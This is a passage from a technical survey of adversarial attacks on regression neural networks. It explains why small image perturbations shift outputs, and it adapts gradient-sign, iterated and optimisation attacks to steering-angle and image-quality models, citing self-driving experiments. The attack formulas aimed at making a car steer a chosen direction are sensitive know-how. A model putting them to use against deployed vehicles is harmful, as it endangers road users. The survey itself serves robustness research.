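The network has k hidden units. Each aⱼ is +1 or −1 at random, and each wⱼ is a random vector of length about 1. Each unit applies the function ψ, which is either smooth or a ReLU. The image x has length √n, so a typical input value has size 1.

For a smooth ψ, the argument runs as follows:

1. The output is a sum of k terms with random signs, divided by √k, so its typical size is about 1.
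2. The gradient is a similar sum of random vectors, and its length is also about 1.
3. In any one direction chosen in advance, the curvature is only about 1/n. Even in the most curved direction it is about 1/√n, ignoring logarithms.
4. Over a distance R, the gradient can therefore change by at most about R/√n. This is negligible next to its length of 1 as long as R is much smaller than √n.

The function is almost linear over distances that are short compared with the length of the image but long compared with 1. A step of constant length along or against the gradient is therefore enough to change the output by more than the output's original size and flip its sign. Up to a constant factor, the step is 1/√n of the image's length, or 1/222 in the steering example. A change of sign has no special meaning in regression, but the theorem still implies that a tiny perturbation can shift the output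 by as much as its typical size.

A ReLU has no second derivative at its corner, so for ReLU networks Bubeck and colleagues bounded the change in the gradient directly. Their proof applies to networks with somewhat more hidden units than input values, but not exponentially many. Daniely and Schacham had already covered networks with far fewer units than inputs, using many gradient steps instead of one. The result for exponentially wide networks remained unproven. For ReLU networks, the attacker can also replace the gradient with the direction Σaⱼwⱼ, which is the same for every image.

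Later work covered more kinds of network. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) proved that the perturbation's relative size tends to zero for a wider range of activation functions ψ, and *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (2021) studied deeper networks.

These networks are untrained, so large gradients evidently require neither noisy labels nor patterns in the data. The theorems don't establish that trained networks are vulnerable for the same reason. The proof relies on the gradient staying nearly constant, but in the trained classifiers that Sotoudeh and Thakur studied, it changed a great deal along the path of an attack.

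### The number of weights

Training labels contain noise. For example, two people rate the same photo differently, and two drivers steer slightly differently around the same bend. A network with enough weights can reproduce this noise on its training images. Bubeck and Sellke (2021) proved in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* that a network fitting the noise with too few weights must have a large Lipschitz constant, which for a smooth function is the largest L2 norm its gradient reaches anywhere.

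Let N be the number of training examples, n the input dimension, and P the number of weights. If a network's mean squared error on the training set is below the noise level by a fixed margin, its Lipschitz constant is at least about √(Nn/P), ignoring logarithmic factors. For a network with as many weights as examples, this lower bound is about √n. To keep the bound from growing with n, the network needs about Nn weights, which is n times the number of examples.

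The proof counts functions. Suppose the labels are +1 or −1 at random:

1. In high dimensions, a function with a small Lipschitz constant L takes nearly the same value on almost all inputs. This property of the input distribution, called isoperimetry, holds for points spread evenly over a sphere, for example.
2. Such a function can rarely be near +1 on many inputs and near −1 on many others. The probability that one given function fits all N random labels is at most about e^(−Nn/L²).
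3. A network with P weights can represent roughly e^P functions that differ noticeably from each other. For one of them to fit the labels, P must be at least about Nn/L², which rearranges to L ≥ √(Nn/P).

This result applies most naturally to regression, where rescaling a network's output would make its predictions wrong. In *The Price of Robustness*, von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026) point out that rescaling a classifier's scores doesn't change its labels, so the Lipschitz constant of the scores is a poor measure of how easily the labels change. For classifiers, they instead use the average distance to the decision boundary and prove a similar law. In their experiments on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, this distance grew with the width of the network.

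The theorem also assumes that no weight is very large. Bubeck and Sellke constructed three-layer networks with very large weights that violate the law. *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (Shmalo, 2026) proves that, for two-layer networks with piecewise linear units, the law holds for weights of any size, up to one logarithmic factor. Each ReLU puts a crease in the function along a flat surface, and creases on different surfaces cannot cancel. If the function has Lipschitz constant L, its gradient can therefore change by at most 2L across a crease, however large the weights are. The result extends to networks with several outputs, where the bound depends on the average amount of noise the network fits per output. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) extends the law to other input distributions.

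The law of robustness does not fully explain attacks on real networks, for three reasons. First, its bound applies only to the function's steepest point. Bubeck and Sellke note that a function can fit the noise while its average squared gradient is exponentially small, so an ordinary test image might lie where the function is flat. Second, extra weights make a smooth fit possible, but training may not find it. Third, the theorem uses the L2 norm, while most attacks limit the perturbation's L∞ norm. Bubeck and Sellke believe that a version holds for L∞ but do not prove it.

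They compared the law with an earlier experiment on MNIST, in a discussion they call highly speculative. They guessed that the 60,000 digits effectively vary in 15 to 150 dimensions instead of 784, in which case the law would require 1 to 10 million weights. In the experiment, accuracy under attack jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 weights and reached about 95% at around 3 million. The law's estimate is a rough match, but much closer than that of the old rule of one weight per example, which would predict tens of thousands.

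### The cost of exact fitting

The law of robustness applies to networks with P weights. Statisticians have also studied how well any method could do, regardless of its size.

Peng and Yang (2025), in *Adversarial learning for nonparametric regression*, assume that each label equals f*(x) plus noise, where f* is an unknown smooth function. The attacker may move a new input x by a distance of up to r, and the error is the largest squared difference between the prediction at the moved input and f*(x). They work out the minimax rate, which is how quickly the error of the best possible method shrinks in the worst case over all such functions:

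r^(2·min(1, β)) + N^(−2β/(2β + n)).

Here β measures how smooth f* is. A function with β = 1 has a bounded slope, and a larger β means that more of its derivatives are bounded. The first term is the change in f* when the input moves. No method can avoid it, because even a perfect predictor would output the value of f* at the moved input. This formalizes Nguyen and Raff's point that the correct output in regression usually changes with the input. The second term is the ordinary error of learning f* from N noisy examples.

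If r is small enough, the first term is smaller than the second, and the attack does not worsen the rate. To reach this rate, the prediction must be accurate everywhere within the attacker's reach, not just on average, because a narrow spike adds almost nothing to the average error but lets the attacker cause a large error. Peng and Yang reach the optimal rate by fitting polynomials to local groups of training points and widening the groups to at least the size of the attack.

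The formula is of little use for images at their full dimension. With n = 49,152, β = 1 and a million examples, the second term is 0.9994, so it has barely shrunk. The rate is informative only if the images effectively vary in far fewer dimensions.

Peng and Yang (2026), in *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression*, then asked what happens when a method must also fit every training label to within a distance δ. This adds a third term to the rate, the average over inputs of

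max (|ξᵢ| − δ)₊²,

where ξᵢ is the noise in training label i, the maximum runs over the training points within distance r of the input, and the subscript + replaces negative values with zero. The mechanism is simple. The attacker moves the input onto a nearby training point, where the predictor must reproduce most of the noise.

How much damage this does depends on δ:

- If δ is larger than a certain multiple of √(log N), it exceeds almost all of the noise values, so the predictor need not fit the noise. The extra term then does not worsen the rate.
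- If δ lies between a constant and a smaller power of log N, and the attacker can typically reach a training point, the error falls more slowly than any power of N.
- If δ is at most a constant multiple of the noise level, the extra term is about Nrⁿ, roughly the number of training points within reach, as long as that number is small. Once it reaches about 1, the error no longer tends to zero, and beyond that it grows with the logarithm of Nrⁿ.

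More data can make an exactly fitted predictor more vulnerable to attack, because it places more noisy points within the attack's reach. In simulations with one input and an attack of size 0.1, Peng and Yang increased the training set from 80 to 300 points. Under attack, the error of an ordinary smooth fit fell from 0.191 to 0.121, while the error of a method that fits every point exactly rose from 1.233 to 2.246.

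They also trained a neural network to predict the fuel economy of cars from weight and horsepower, using 300 cars for training and 92 for testing. Between the 30th and the 1,000th pass through the training data, the ordinary test error rose by 14%, from 0.595 to 0.681, while the error under attack more than doubled, from 1.313 to 3.042. The attack could change each input by a tenth of its range, so the altered inputs sometimes described a noticeably different car. That can explain some of the error under attack, but not why this error grew during training. The growth was less pronounced with seven inputs.

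Peng and Yang conclude that no network that fits its training data this closely can be optimally robust. Their theorem is much weaker for image networks. With r = 2/255 and n = 49,152, Nrⁿ has more than 100,000 zeros after the decimal point. Almost no image has a different training image within the attacker's reach, so the attacks on steering and quality networks cannot work by moving an image onto a noisy training example. Exact fitting might still make the function steep over a wider area around each training image, but that would result from how networks train, not from the theorem.

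### How more weights can help while exact fitting harms

The law of robustness applies to networks of different sizes that all fit the noise, whereas the interpolation result covers predictors of any size that differ in how closely they fit. The two are compatible because exact fitting determines the function's values at the training points, while the number of weights affects its shape between them.

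Suppose the inputs of two training examples lie a distance s apart, and noise makes their labels differ by 0.2. Any function that fits both examples exactly must have a slope of at least 0.2/s somewhere between them, however many weights it has. When each example has only one or two inputs, adding data makes s smaller and the required slope larger, as in the simulations.

Bubeck and Sellke note that in high dimensions, random points on a sphere of radius 1 are almost certainly all at least 1 apart, unless there are extremely many. A function can therefore fit any labels without a steep slope by having a separate bump around each point. Specifying the position and label of every bump takes N(n + 1) numbers for N points in n dimensions, which is why smooth fitting needs so many weights. With fewer weights, the bumps must share them and the function becomes steeper.

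Both results support stopping training before the network fits the noise. In the fuel-economy experiment, the error under attack was lowest after 20 passes and the ordinary error after 30. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues likewise found that classifiers' gradients grew much larger as they gained their last few points of accuracy.

### Faint patterns that predict the target

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar et al., 2019) argues that the gradient often reflects real information in the data, whereas the accounts above all treat it as a by-product of random weights or noise. The paper defines a feature as any function that turns an image into a number. A feature is useful if it correlates with the correct label, and non-robust if a small perturbation can destroy or reverse that correlation. Ordinary training rewards a network for using any useful feature, whether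 or not people can see it.

Their main experiment tested whether perturbations contain such features. They took each CIFAR-10 training photo, picked a new class at random, and perturbed the photo slightly until a trained classifier assigned it to that class. They then labelled the photo with the new class, so a photo that still looked like a dog might be labelled "cat". A new classifier trained only on these seemingly mislabelled photos reached 63.3% accuracy on ordinary test photos with correct labels, where guessing would give 10%. Training on the original photos gave 95.3%.

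The perturbations might also have slightly altered visible features. Ilyas and colleagues cite an analysis by Gabriel Goh, who found that this leakage could account for a small part of the accuracy. A second version of the experiment answers this objection by always giving each class the same wrong label, so that a network relying on visible features would answer wrongly on the test photos. Accuracy was still 43.7%, and it was 64.4% on a simplified version of ImageNet, a large photo collection.

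In one experiment, researchers rebuilt the training photos to keep only the features used by a classifier trained to resist attacks. Ordinary training on these photos produced a classifier with some resistance. The training data can therefore affect vulnerability even when the training method stays the same.

Linear regression shows why faint patterns can produce large gradients. Suppose a pattern's strength varies across images with standard deviation s and is uncorrelated with the strengths of the other patterns. If its correlation with the target is ρ and the target's standard deviation is σ, least squares gives the pattern a weight of ρσ/s. A fainter pattern has a smaller s, so it needs a larger weight to have the same effect on the prediction.

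If a steering angle has standard deviation σ = 0.3, a pattern with correlation ρ = 0.2 and standard deviation s = 0.05, measured as Euclidean length, has a weight of 1.2. The pattern explains 4% of the variance in the angle, but moving the image by 0.25 along it shifts the output by 0.3. If the pattern covers all 49,152 image values evenly, each value changes by less than a third of a brightness step. Ilyas and colleagues prove a similar result for classifying points from two Gaussian distributions, where vulnerability arises because the directions in which the data vary little don't match those in which the attacker's budget is small.

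Critics have mostly disputed the claim that this explains all adversarial perturbations. Preetum Nakkiran constructed perturbations from which a new classifier could learn nothing useful, and Ilyas and colleagues accept that other causes exist. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases "adversarial bugs", meaning blind spots of one set of weights. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions how useful the features are, arguing that features as useful as natural ones should also be enough to learn good general-purpose representations of images, not just to classify them.

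The relabelling experiment is still strong evidence that many perturbations carry information about the classes, since a classifier can't learn to recognise ordinary photos from meaningless noise. It doesn't show what share of the gradient comes from that information.

### Overlapping features inside the network

A newer explanation is that networks store features in overlapping directions, which researchers call superposition. A layer with m units can have at most m directions at right angles to each other, so a network that represents more than m features there must let some of their directions overlap. Changing one feature then slightly changes the readings of others. Few features are active at once in ordinary images, so this interference stays small, but an attacker can activate many weak features together so that their interference adds up.

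In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) tested this on small linear networks that had to pass several classes through a narrower layer. Perturbations found by an iterated gradient attack had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 with the direction predicted from the overlaps between features, where 1 means the same direction. When the layer had one unit per class, the features no longer overlapped and all 1,000 attacks failed.

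In larger image classifiers, the effect depended on the width of the last layer before the output. When that layer had 2 units for the ten CIFAR-10 classes, the overlaps predicted how an attack would affect the other classes, with a correlation of 0.89. With 10 units, the correlation was only 0.16, although attacks still succeeded. Stevinson and colleagues therefore describe superposition as sufficient for vulnerability but not necessary. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) concludes that superposition is at least one cause.

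Superposition and faint patterns can both contribute to large input gradients. A pattern may affect the output because it predicts the target, or because its direction happens to overlap with that of a feature that does. Nguyen and Raff propose another cause, numerical instability, and designed their training penalty to reduce it.

### Predictions for regression networks

Each explanation implies that the input gradient of a regression network should grow under different conditions.

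| Proposed cause | Conditions for a larger input gradient |
|---|---|
| Initial weights | Larger images with the same content, even before training |
| Too few weights | Smaller networks that fit equally noisy labels equally well |
| Exact fitting | Late in training, with noisy labels and training points close together |
| Faint predictive patterns | Tasks in which fine pixel patterns carry information about the target |
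| Overlapping features | Narrow layers that must carry many features |

The explanation based on faint patterns applies differently to image-quality and steering networks. A network that predicts image quality has to respond to fine patterns such as grain, blur and compression marks. The position of the road is a coarse feature, so a steering network could in principle ignore fine patterns, though it will use them if they reduce its training error.

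Superposition should matter most for networks with many outputs. A depth network that passes an image through a narrow layer before predicting thousands of distances has to represent many features in few dimensions. A network with a single output doesn't have to keep different outputs separate, but unrelated features can still overlap with the one direction that determines its output.

A version of the relabelling experiment would test the role of faint patterns. Researchers could perturb each road image until a trained network outputs a randomly chosen angle, label the image with that angle, and train a new network on the relabelled images. If the new network predicted real steering angles better than a constant guess, the perturbations would have to contain information about steering. If it did no better, the gradient would more likely come from random weights or fitted noise.

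## Attack algorithms for continuous outputs

To attack a regression network, one has to choose an objective, a number for the algorithm to maximise or minimise. One option is to maximise the squared output shift, (f(x′) − f(x))², where x is the original image and x′ is the perturbed one. The gradient of this objective is zero at x′ = x, so an algorithm that starts at the original image and follows the gradient never moves.

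### The zero-gradient trap

The gradient of the squared shift is 2(f(x′) − f(x))∇f(x′). At x′ = x the bracket is zero, so the gradient vanishes, as the gradient of the prediction error does when the prediction is exactly right. The original image minimises the quantity the attacker wants to maximise. A gradient-sign step from this point leaves every pixel unchanged because the sign of zero is zero.

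Balda and colleagues ran into this problem with networks that colour grey photos. Because the true colours are generally unknown, they treated the network's own output as correct, which made the gradient vanish. The same can happen with optical flow, the motion of each pixel between two video frames. When the true motion is unknown, *Test-Time Defense Against Adversarial Attacks via Stochastic Resonance of Latent Ensembles* (2025) uses the network's output on the unattacked frames instead. Its objective is the average unsquared distance between flow vectors. This distance has no well-defined gradient at zero, so an attack that starts there still has no direction to follow.

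Other objectives avoid the trap:

| Objective | Gradient at the original image | Effect of the first step |
|---|---|---|
| Maximise (f(x′) − f(x))² | 0 | None |
| Maximise f(x′) | ∇f(x) | Raises the output |
| Maximise (f(x′) − y)², where y is the correct value | 2(f(x) − y)∇f(x) | Enlarges the existing error |
| Minimise (f(x′) − f(x) − Δ)² | −2Δ∇f(x) | Moves the output towards f(x) + Δ |

When the loss is measured against the correct value y, the attacker can't choose which way the output moves. If the correct steering angle is 0.10 and the network outputs 0.15, the gradient points towards higher outputs. Shifting the output up by 0.3 gives an error of 0.35, while shifting it down by the same amount would give only 0.25. Using y suits a researcher who wants the largest error, but not an attacker who wants the car to turn a particular way.

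A random start also works. The attacker first adds a little noise, which moves the output slightly up or down, so the bracketed term is no longer zero. Even a tiny shift is enough because the sign step ignores the size of the gradient. For a network with one output, the noise randomly determines the direction of the attack; if it raises the output, the attack raises it further.

The noise uses up some of the perturbation budget. The software library *Torchattacks* (2020) includes a version that moves every value by α in a random direction, then takes gradient-sign steps of ε − α. Its example sets α to half of ε. On a linear function, one step then produces about half of the largest possible shift, two steps produce three quarters, and three steps produce all of it.

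### One gradient-sign step or many

The single-step attack is x′ = x + sε·sign(∇f(x)), where ε is the step size and s is +1 to raise the output or −1 to lower it. The attacker needs the image and the network's weights, but not the correct answer.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SEGA*, choose the direction of the attack from the score. On a scale from 0 to 100, they lower scores above 50 and raise the others, so the attack moves each score towards the end of the scale with more room. An attacker can also try both directions and keep the larger shift, which takes only one more run of the network.

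The iterated attack recalculates the gradient after each small step of size α:

xₘ₊₁ = Clip(xₘ + sα·sign(∇f(xₘ))), starting from x₀ = x.

Clip moves any value that is more than ε from its original back to a distance of ε, and keeps all values between 0 and 1.

The step size determines how well an attack can recover from steps in the wrong direction. Singh and colleagues used ten steps of ε/4, so an input value that moves the wrong way for the first three steps can still reach the correct edge of the budget in the remaining seven. Balda and colleagues used T steps of ε/T, which keeps the total change within ε, but an input value reaches the edge only if its gradient keeps the same sign throughout.

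Singh and colleagues also saved each attacked photo as an 8-bit file and scored the saved version, so their results apply to ordinary image files, not just to the attack program's more precise values. At a budget of 2/255, each attack step was only half a brightness level, so rounding to 8 bits could have removed part of the perturbation.

### Stopping at a chosen shift

The brain-signal study by Meng, Lin and colleagues (2019) adapted the iterated attack to move the output up by a chosen amount t. Its objective is

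ℓ(x′) = max{f(x) + t − f(x′), 0},

and the attack minimises this with

xₘ₊₁ = Clip(xₘ − α·sign(∇ℓ(xₘ))).

At the original image, ℓ equals t and its gradient is −∇f(x), so the attack avoids the trap and starts by raising the output. Once the output has risen by t, ℓ and its gradient are zero, so any remaining iterations leave the input unchanged. To lower the output instead, the attacker replaces the objective with max{f(x′) − f(x) + t, 0}.

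Meng and colleagues state their goal relative to the correct value y, as f(x′) ≥ y + t, but their algorithms and success rates use the change from the network's original output. The attacker therefore needs the network's weights and a value for t, but not y.

The attack keeps changing the input until the output passes the target, so it can overshoot. With t = 0.2, the average output typically rose by between 0.22 and 0.26. A target can also be impossible to reach. If a steering network's output can't exceed 1 and is already 0.9, no perturbation can raise it by 0.3, although one might lower it by that much.

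### The smallest perturbation that reaches a target

The attacks above fix the budget or the number of steps. An attacker can instead fix an output shift of size t and look for the shortest perturbation that achieves it. For a linear function, the shortest perturbation in the L2 norm has length t/‖∇f(x)‖₂.

Meng and colleagues' version of the Carlini–Wagner attack minimises

‖x′ − x‖₂ + c·max{f(x) + t − f(x′), 0}.

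The weight c sets how much the output shift matters relative to the perturbation's length. On a linear function, moving a distance r along the gradient adds r to the first term and subtracts cr‖∇f(x)‖₂ from the second. The best choice is therefore not to move if c is below 1/‖∇f(x)‖₂, and to move until the output has shifted by t if c is above it. The attacker doesn't know the right c for a real network in advance, so the algorithm searches for it, lowering c after a success and raising it after a failure. Meng and colleagues used nine rounds of this search.

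The algorithm also writes each input value as ½(tanh ω + 1) and optimises ω. This expression always lies between 0 and 1, so the algorithm doesn't need to clip the values.

In tests, the optimisation attack raised the average output by almost exactly the target of 0.2. The perturbations from the iterated sign attack were typically two to four times as long. This comparison favours the optimisation attack, because it minimises the L2 norm used to measure length, while the sign attack limits the L∞ norm. The optimisation attack also took much more computation. Random noise about as long as the longer perturbations never moved the output by 0.2.

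Deng and colleagues used a similar method on steering networks. They minimised ‖δ‖₂ + J(Clip(x + δ), f(x) + Δ), where J measures the error relative to the target output. They set Δ to 0.3 and allowed up to 100 iterations. As printed, the formula has no weight like c. If J is the squared error, the exact minimum falls short of the target, because near the target, enlarging δ barely reduces the error but still increases ‖δ‖₂ at the same rate. A working attack needs a suitable weight, or a rule that stops it once the output has shifted enough.

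### Boundary-based attacks

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, also searched for the smallest perturbation, but for classifiers. Their two-class version applies to a classifier whose label is the sign of f(x), so the decision boundary is where f is zero. The algorithm treats f as linear and moves the image to the nearest point where this approximation equals zero:

xᵢ₊₁ = xᵢ − f(xᵢ)∇f(xᵢ)/‖∇f(xᵢ)‖₂².

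The algorithm repeats this step until the label changes. The image often ends up on the boundary, so it lengthens the total perturbation by 2% to cross the boundary.

This rule doesn't make sense as it stands for a steering network, where an output of zero means driving straight ahead. The attack would push the output for every image towards zero, so it would hardly change an image of a straight road. With more than two classes, the algorithm also compares the distances to several class boundaries, but a network with a single continuous output has no such boundaries.

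The attacker can replace zero with a target output, which gives

xᵢ₊₁ = xᵢ + (f(x) + Δ − f(xᵢ))∇f(xᵢ)/‖∇f(xᵢ)‖₂².

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues note that their two-class DeepFool algorithm is a form of Newton's method for solving equations. Newton's method works for any target value, so DeepFool, like the Carlini–Wagner attack, can be adapted to regression, contrary to Deng and colleagues' claim. The result is less meaningful in regression, however, because the distance to f(x) + Δ depends partly on the researcher's choice of Δ, whereas the distance to a classifier's boundary depends only on the network and the image.

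### One perturbation for many images

A universal perturbation is a single δ that shifts the output by more than a threshold on most images of a given kind. In *UniAda*, Zhang, Keung and colleagues (2026) compute one for a whole driving recording. They choose a direction, such as turning right, add up the losses for all the frames, and follow the gradient of the sum. Their networks output both steering and acceleration, so the algorithm adjusts the weight of each objective to make both progress at a similar rate.

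Under the linear approximation, adding the same perturbation δ to every image shifts the output by δ·ḡ on average, where ḡ is the average of the images' input gradients. The best such perturbation is ε·sign(ḡ), which gives an average shift of ε‖ḡ‖₁. Perturbing each image separately gives a larger average shift if any pixel's gradient changes sign between images, because contributions with opposite signs partly cancel in ḡ. Otherwise, the two average shifts are equal.

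Deng and colleagues tested two other ways to make a universal perturbation. One starts with a perturbation for a single image, then goes through the other images and makes the smallest change needed for each. The other trains a second neural network to produce the perturbation. They also trained such a network to produce a different perturbation for each image.

To use a universal perturbation, the attacker needs the network's gradients and a sample of suitable images beforehand, but no gradients during the attack. This makes the attack faster, which matters when the target is a moving car. In Deng and colleagues' tests, adding a universal perturbation took almost no time, while the iterated sign attack added 0.04 to 0.06 seconds per image and the optimisation attack added 0.10 to 0.24 seconds.

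### Several outputs and tables of numbers

For a network with several outputs, the predicted shift is Jδ, where J is the Jacobian, and the attacker can maximise ‖Jδ‖ directly. This avoids the zero-gradient problem because it uses the derivatives of the outputs rather than the gradient of an error that starts at zero.

The best perturbation depends on how the attacker measures both the input change and the output shift. With the L2 norm for both, the best perturbation lies along the input direction that J stretches most, which a standard matrix calculation finds. With an L∞ budget and the L2 norm for the output, Balda and colleagues note that the exact problem is NP-hard, meaning no known method solves it efficiently in general. Storing J can also be impractical, since it has more than 800 billion entries for a network that rebuilds colour images of 680 by 480 pixels.

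Tabular data has far fewer inputs, and Gupta, Pesquet-Popescu and colleagues (2021) designed an attack for it in *An Adversarial Attacker for Neural Networks in Regression Problems*. They scale each input by how much it normally varies, use J to find the best δ, and then test both δ and −δ. Both are predicted to change the output by the same amount, so the attack keeps the one that moves the actual output further from the correct value, or from the original output if the correct value is unknown.

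The attacker can also hold some inputs fixed, such as an airline's name in a table of flights. The attacker must exclude those inputs before solving for δ, because deleting their changes afterwards would leave part of the budget unused.

On a flight-arrival network, the attack raised the average error from 0.0092 to 0.0209, while random noise of the same size raised it only to 0.0096. Gupta and colleagues also tried improving the perturbation with more gradient steps, but this helped only slightly when they used the L2 norm for the output. That suggests the linear approximation was already good for these networks, which were much smaller than most image networks.

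### Why one weak attack cannot show robustness

An attack that shifts the output by 0.1 proves that the largest possible shift within the budget is at least 0.1. It does not set an upper limit, because a better algorithm might find a shift of 0.5. The zero-gradient trap is an extreme case, since an attack caught in it would produce no shift on any network.

A weak attack can rank networks in the wrong order. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues estimated the smallest perturbation that fooled two image classifiers, CaffeNet and GoogLeNet. With the gradient-sign step, the estimates were 3.5% of the image's L2 length for CaffeNet and 4.7% for GoogLeNet, so GoogLeNet looked more robust. With DeepFool, they were 0.27% and 0.19%, which reverses the order. Part of the gap between the two attacks comes from measuring perturbations by L2 length and using a single ε for all images in the sign attack. But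 the DeepFool perturbations also fooled the networks, so the gradient-sign estimates greatly overstated how much change an attacker needs.

Running an attack for too few iterations can hide a network's weakness. *CosPGD* (2023) compared its own iterated attack with the standard one on an optical-flow network. The two were about equally good at changing the original output after three or five iterations, but CosPGD was clearly stronger from the tenth onwards.

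An attack can also fail because of its objective. *A Perturbation-Constrained Adversarial Attack for Evaluating the Robustness of Optical Flow* (2022) tried to make networks output zero motion everywhere. When the objective was based on the angle between the output and the target, the perturbation kept its initial values, because a zero vector has no direction and therefore forms no angle with the output.

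Deng and colleagues' iterated sign attack succeeded far less often than their optimisation attack on the same steering networks. However, they capped the sign attack's change to each pixel at ε = 0.01, while the optimisation attack had only a penalty on the perturbation's length. The results therefore don't separate the effect of the algorithm from the effect of perturbation size.

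## Experiments on steering-angle networks

Udacity, an online-course company, ran a contest to predict a driver's steering angle from images taken by the car's front camera. Deng and colleagues trained three networks on 33,805 frames from the contest and held back 5,614 for testing. The first network, Epoch, was a contest entry. The second follows a design by the chip maker Nvidia, and the third is the image classifier VGG16 with a new output layer. Their accuracy would have placed them sixth to eighth in the contest.

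The success threshold of 0.3 is larger than the root-mean-square error on the test frames (0.207) of a program that always outputs zero, meaning straight ahead. Deng and colleagues chose 0.3 partly because a path drawn with that much extra steering clearly turns the wrong way. The table gives the share of images on which each attack passed the threshold.

| Attack | Epoch | Nvidia | VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|
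| Iterated sign attack | 59.2% | 31.8% | 16.2% |
| Optimisation, one perturbation per image | 91.2% | 99.3% | 95.8% |
| Optimisation, one perturbation for all images | 100% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Generator network, one perturbation per image | 100% | 99.5% | 98.0% |
| Generator network, one perturbation for all images | 99.8% | 96.4% | 96.3% |

### Why the sign attack did worse

Deng and colleagues attribute the gap to the algorithms. The sign attack only adds gradient signs over five steps, while the optimisation attack searches for up to 100 steps. The generator networks seem to have learned what matters for steering, since their perturbations, when amplified, look like the lane markings in the photo.

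The attacks also differed greatly in how much they could change each pixel value. The sign attack could change a value by at most 0.01, or about 2.5 brightness steps, and the generators by up to 0.3, or about 77 steps. The optimisation attack had no cap. It used the Adam algorithm, which moves each value by roughly a set amount per step, here 0.005, so 100 steps could in principle change a value by 0.5.

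On the linear account, an output shift of 0.3 requires a gradient with an L1 norm of 30 if the budget is 0.01, but a norm of only 1 if the budget is 0.3. Even the gradient of an image's rescaled average brightness has a norm of 2, so a perturbation that used the generators' full budget could push that measure past the threshold. Training also rewarded the generators for keeping the image realistic, so they may have used much less than the full budget.

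The results in the table suggest that the perturbations differed in size. At equal size, a perturbation shared by all images can't succeed more often than the best perturbation for each image, yet the optimisation attack succeeded more often with a shared perturbation on all three networks. Deng and colleagues note that the shared version distorted the images more than the other attacks did.

The size of the sign attack's perturbation is unclear. Deng and colleagues call it a big distortion in an example where it shifted the output by only 0.07, which is an odd description of a change of 2.5 brightness levels. If 0.01 was the size of each of the five steps instead of the total, the perturbation could reach 0.05, or about 13 brightness levels, which is still far less than the generators were allowed.

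### Retraining on attacked images

Deng and colleagues then retrained each network five times, each time adding images from one of the five attacks to the training data. The sign attack's success rate fell in every case, from 31.8% to between 11% and 16% on the Nvidia network, from 16.2% to between 3% and 7% on VGG16, and from 59.2% to between 39% and 53% on Epoch. The other four attacks still succeeded on at least 89% of images against all 15 retrained networks. Retraining changed the networks' errors on unattacked images little.

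The choice of attack used to generate the extra images made little difference. On the Nvidia network, retraining on images from the sign attack cut the sign attack's success rate to 12.0%, and retraining on images from the shared optimisation attack cut it to 11.2%. Retraining may therefore have made the networks a little less sensitive to perturbations in general, rather than training them to recognise one kind.

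A success rate can show that retraining made a network less sensitive only if the attack has a fixed budget. The optimisation attack has no fixed budget, so it can use a larger perturbation against a less sensitive network and still reach its target. Testing whether retraining made that attack harder would require comparing perturbation sizes before and after retraining.

### Large error ratios from small shifts

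In *Are Self-Driving Cars Secure?* (2019), Chernikova, Oprea and colleagues attacked a version of the Epoch network using 100 Udacity images. They divided the squared error after the attack by the squared error before it, rather than setting a threshold. The ratio was 2.4 for the median image, more than 20 for a tenth of the images, and 69 in the worst case.

These ratios exaggerate the effect. A 69-fold increase in squared error is only an 8.3-fold increase in error, and the ratio is highest where the original prediction was nearly perfect. The largest squared error rose from 0.002 to 0.014. Since one unit of angle is 25 degrees, the corresponding error rose from about 1.1 to 3.0 degrees. In the example that Chernikova and colleagues show, the predicted angle moved from −4.25 to −2.25 degrees.

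The perturbations were also tiny. Ninety per cent had an L2 norm below 0.57. Spread evenly over a 128 by 128 pixel image, a norm of 0.57 changes each colour value by about two-thirds of an 8-bit brightness step. The median norm was 0.05, which equates to about a seventeenth of a step. Rounding to 8 bits would erase much of a perturbation that small unless it was concentrated in a few pixels.

The objective helps to explain why so many perturbations were small. The attack minimises

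‖δ‖₂ − c(f(x + δ) − y)²,

where y is the correct angle and c was 100. As in the adapted Carlini–Wagner attack, a small step along the gradient pays off only if the gradient is long enough. Here the condition is 2c|e|‖∇f(x)‖₂ > 1, where e is the network's original error, so if e is 0.005, the gradient must be longer than 1. An algorithm that starts at the original image may therefore barely change images that the network already predicts well, which is a milder form of the zero-gradient trap.

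### Attacks and random noise of equal size

*Adversarial Driving* (Wu, Yunas and colleagues, 2021) compares an attack with random noise of exactly the same size, as a test of the linear account requires. The network follows the Nvidia design and has about 2.9 million weights. Its input is an image of 160 by 320 pixels, or 153,600 colour values, and its output ranges from −1 to 1 during normal driving.

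The attack was a single gradient-sign step. The noise moved every value by the same amount, up or down at random. The table gives the average output shift over 800 attacks. The budgets appear to be in brightness steps out of 255.

| Budget | Random noise | One perturbation for all images | One perturbation per image | Last column divided by noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0002 | 0.037 | 0.145 | about 720 |
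| 1 | 0.0020 | 0.111 | 0.478 | 239 |
| 2 | 0.0048 | 0.129 | 0.733 | 153 |
| 4 | 0.0150 | 0.113 | 1.490 | 99 |
| 8 | 0.0278 | 0.128 | 2.447 | 88 |

Under the linear account, an aligned perturbation can shift the output by at most √153,600, or about 392, times the standard deviation of the shifts from random noise. The table gives average absolute shifts, which for noise are about 0.8 of the standard deviation, so the predicted ratio is about 490 if all gradient entries have the same size and about 390 if they follow a bell curve. The measured ratio at a budget of one brightness step was 239, which is the same order of magnitude.

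A linear approximation of the network does not describe what happens as the budget changes. If the network were linear, the shifts from noise and from the attack would both grow in proportion to the budget, and their ratio would stay the same. Between budgets of 0.1 and 8, the shift from noise grew 139-fold, but the shift from the attack grew only 17-fold. The average slope along the attack step, which is the attack's shift divided by the budget, fell from about 370 to 78.

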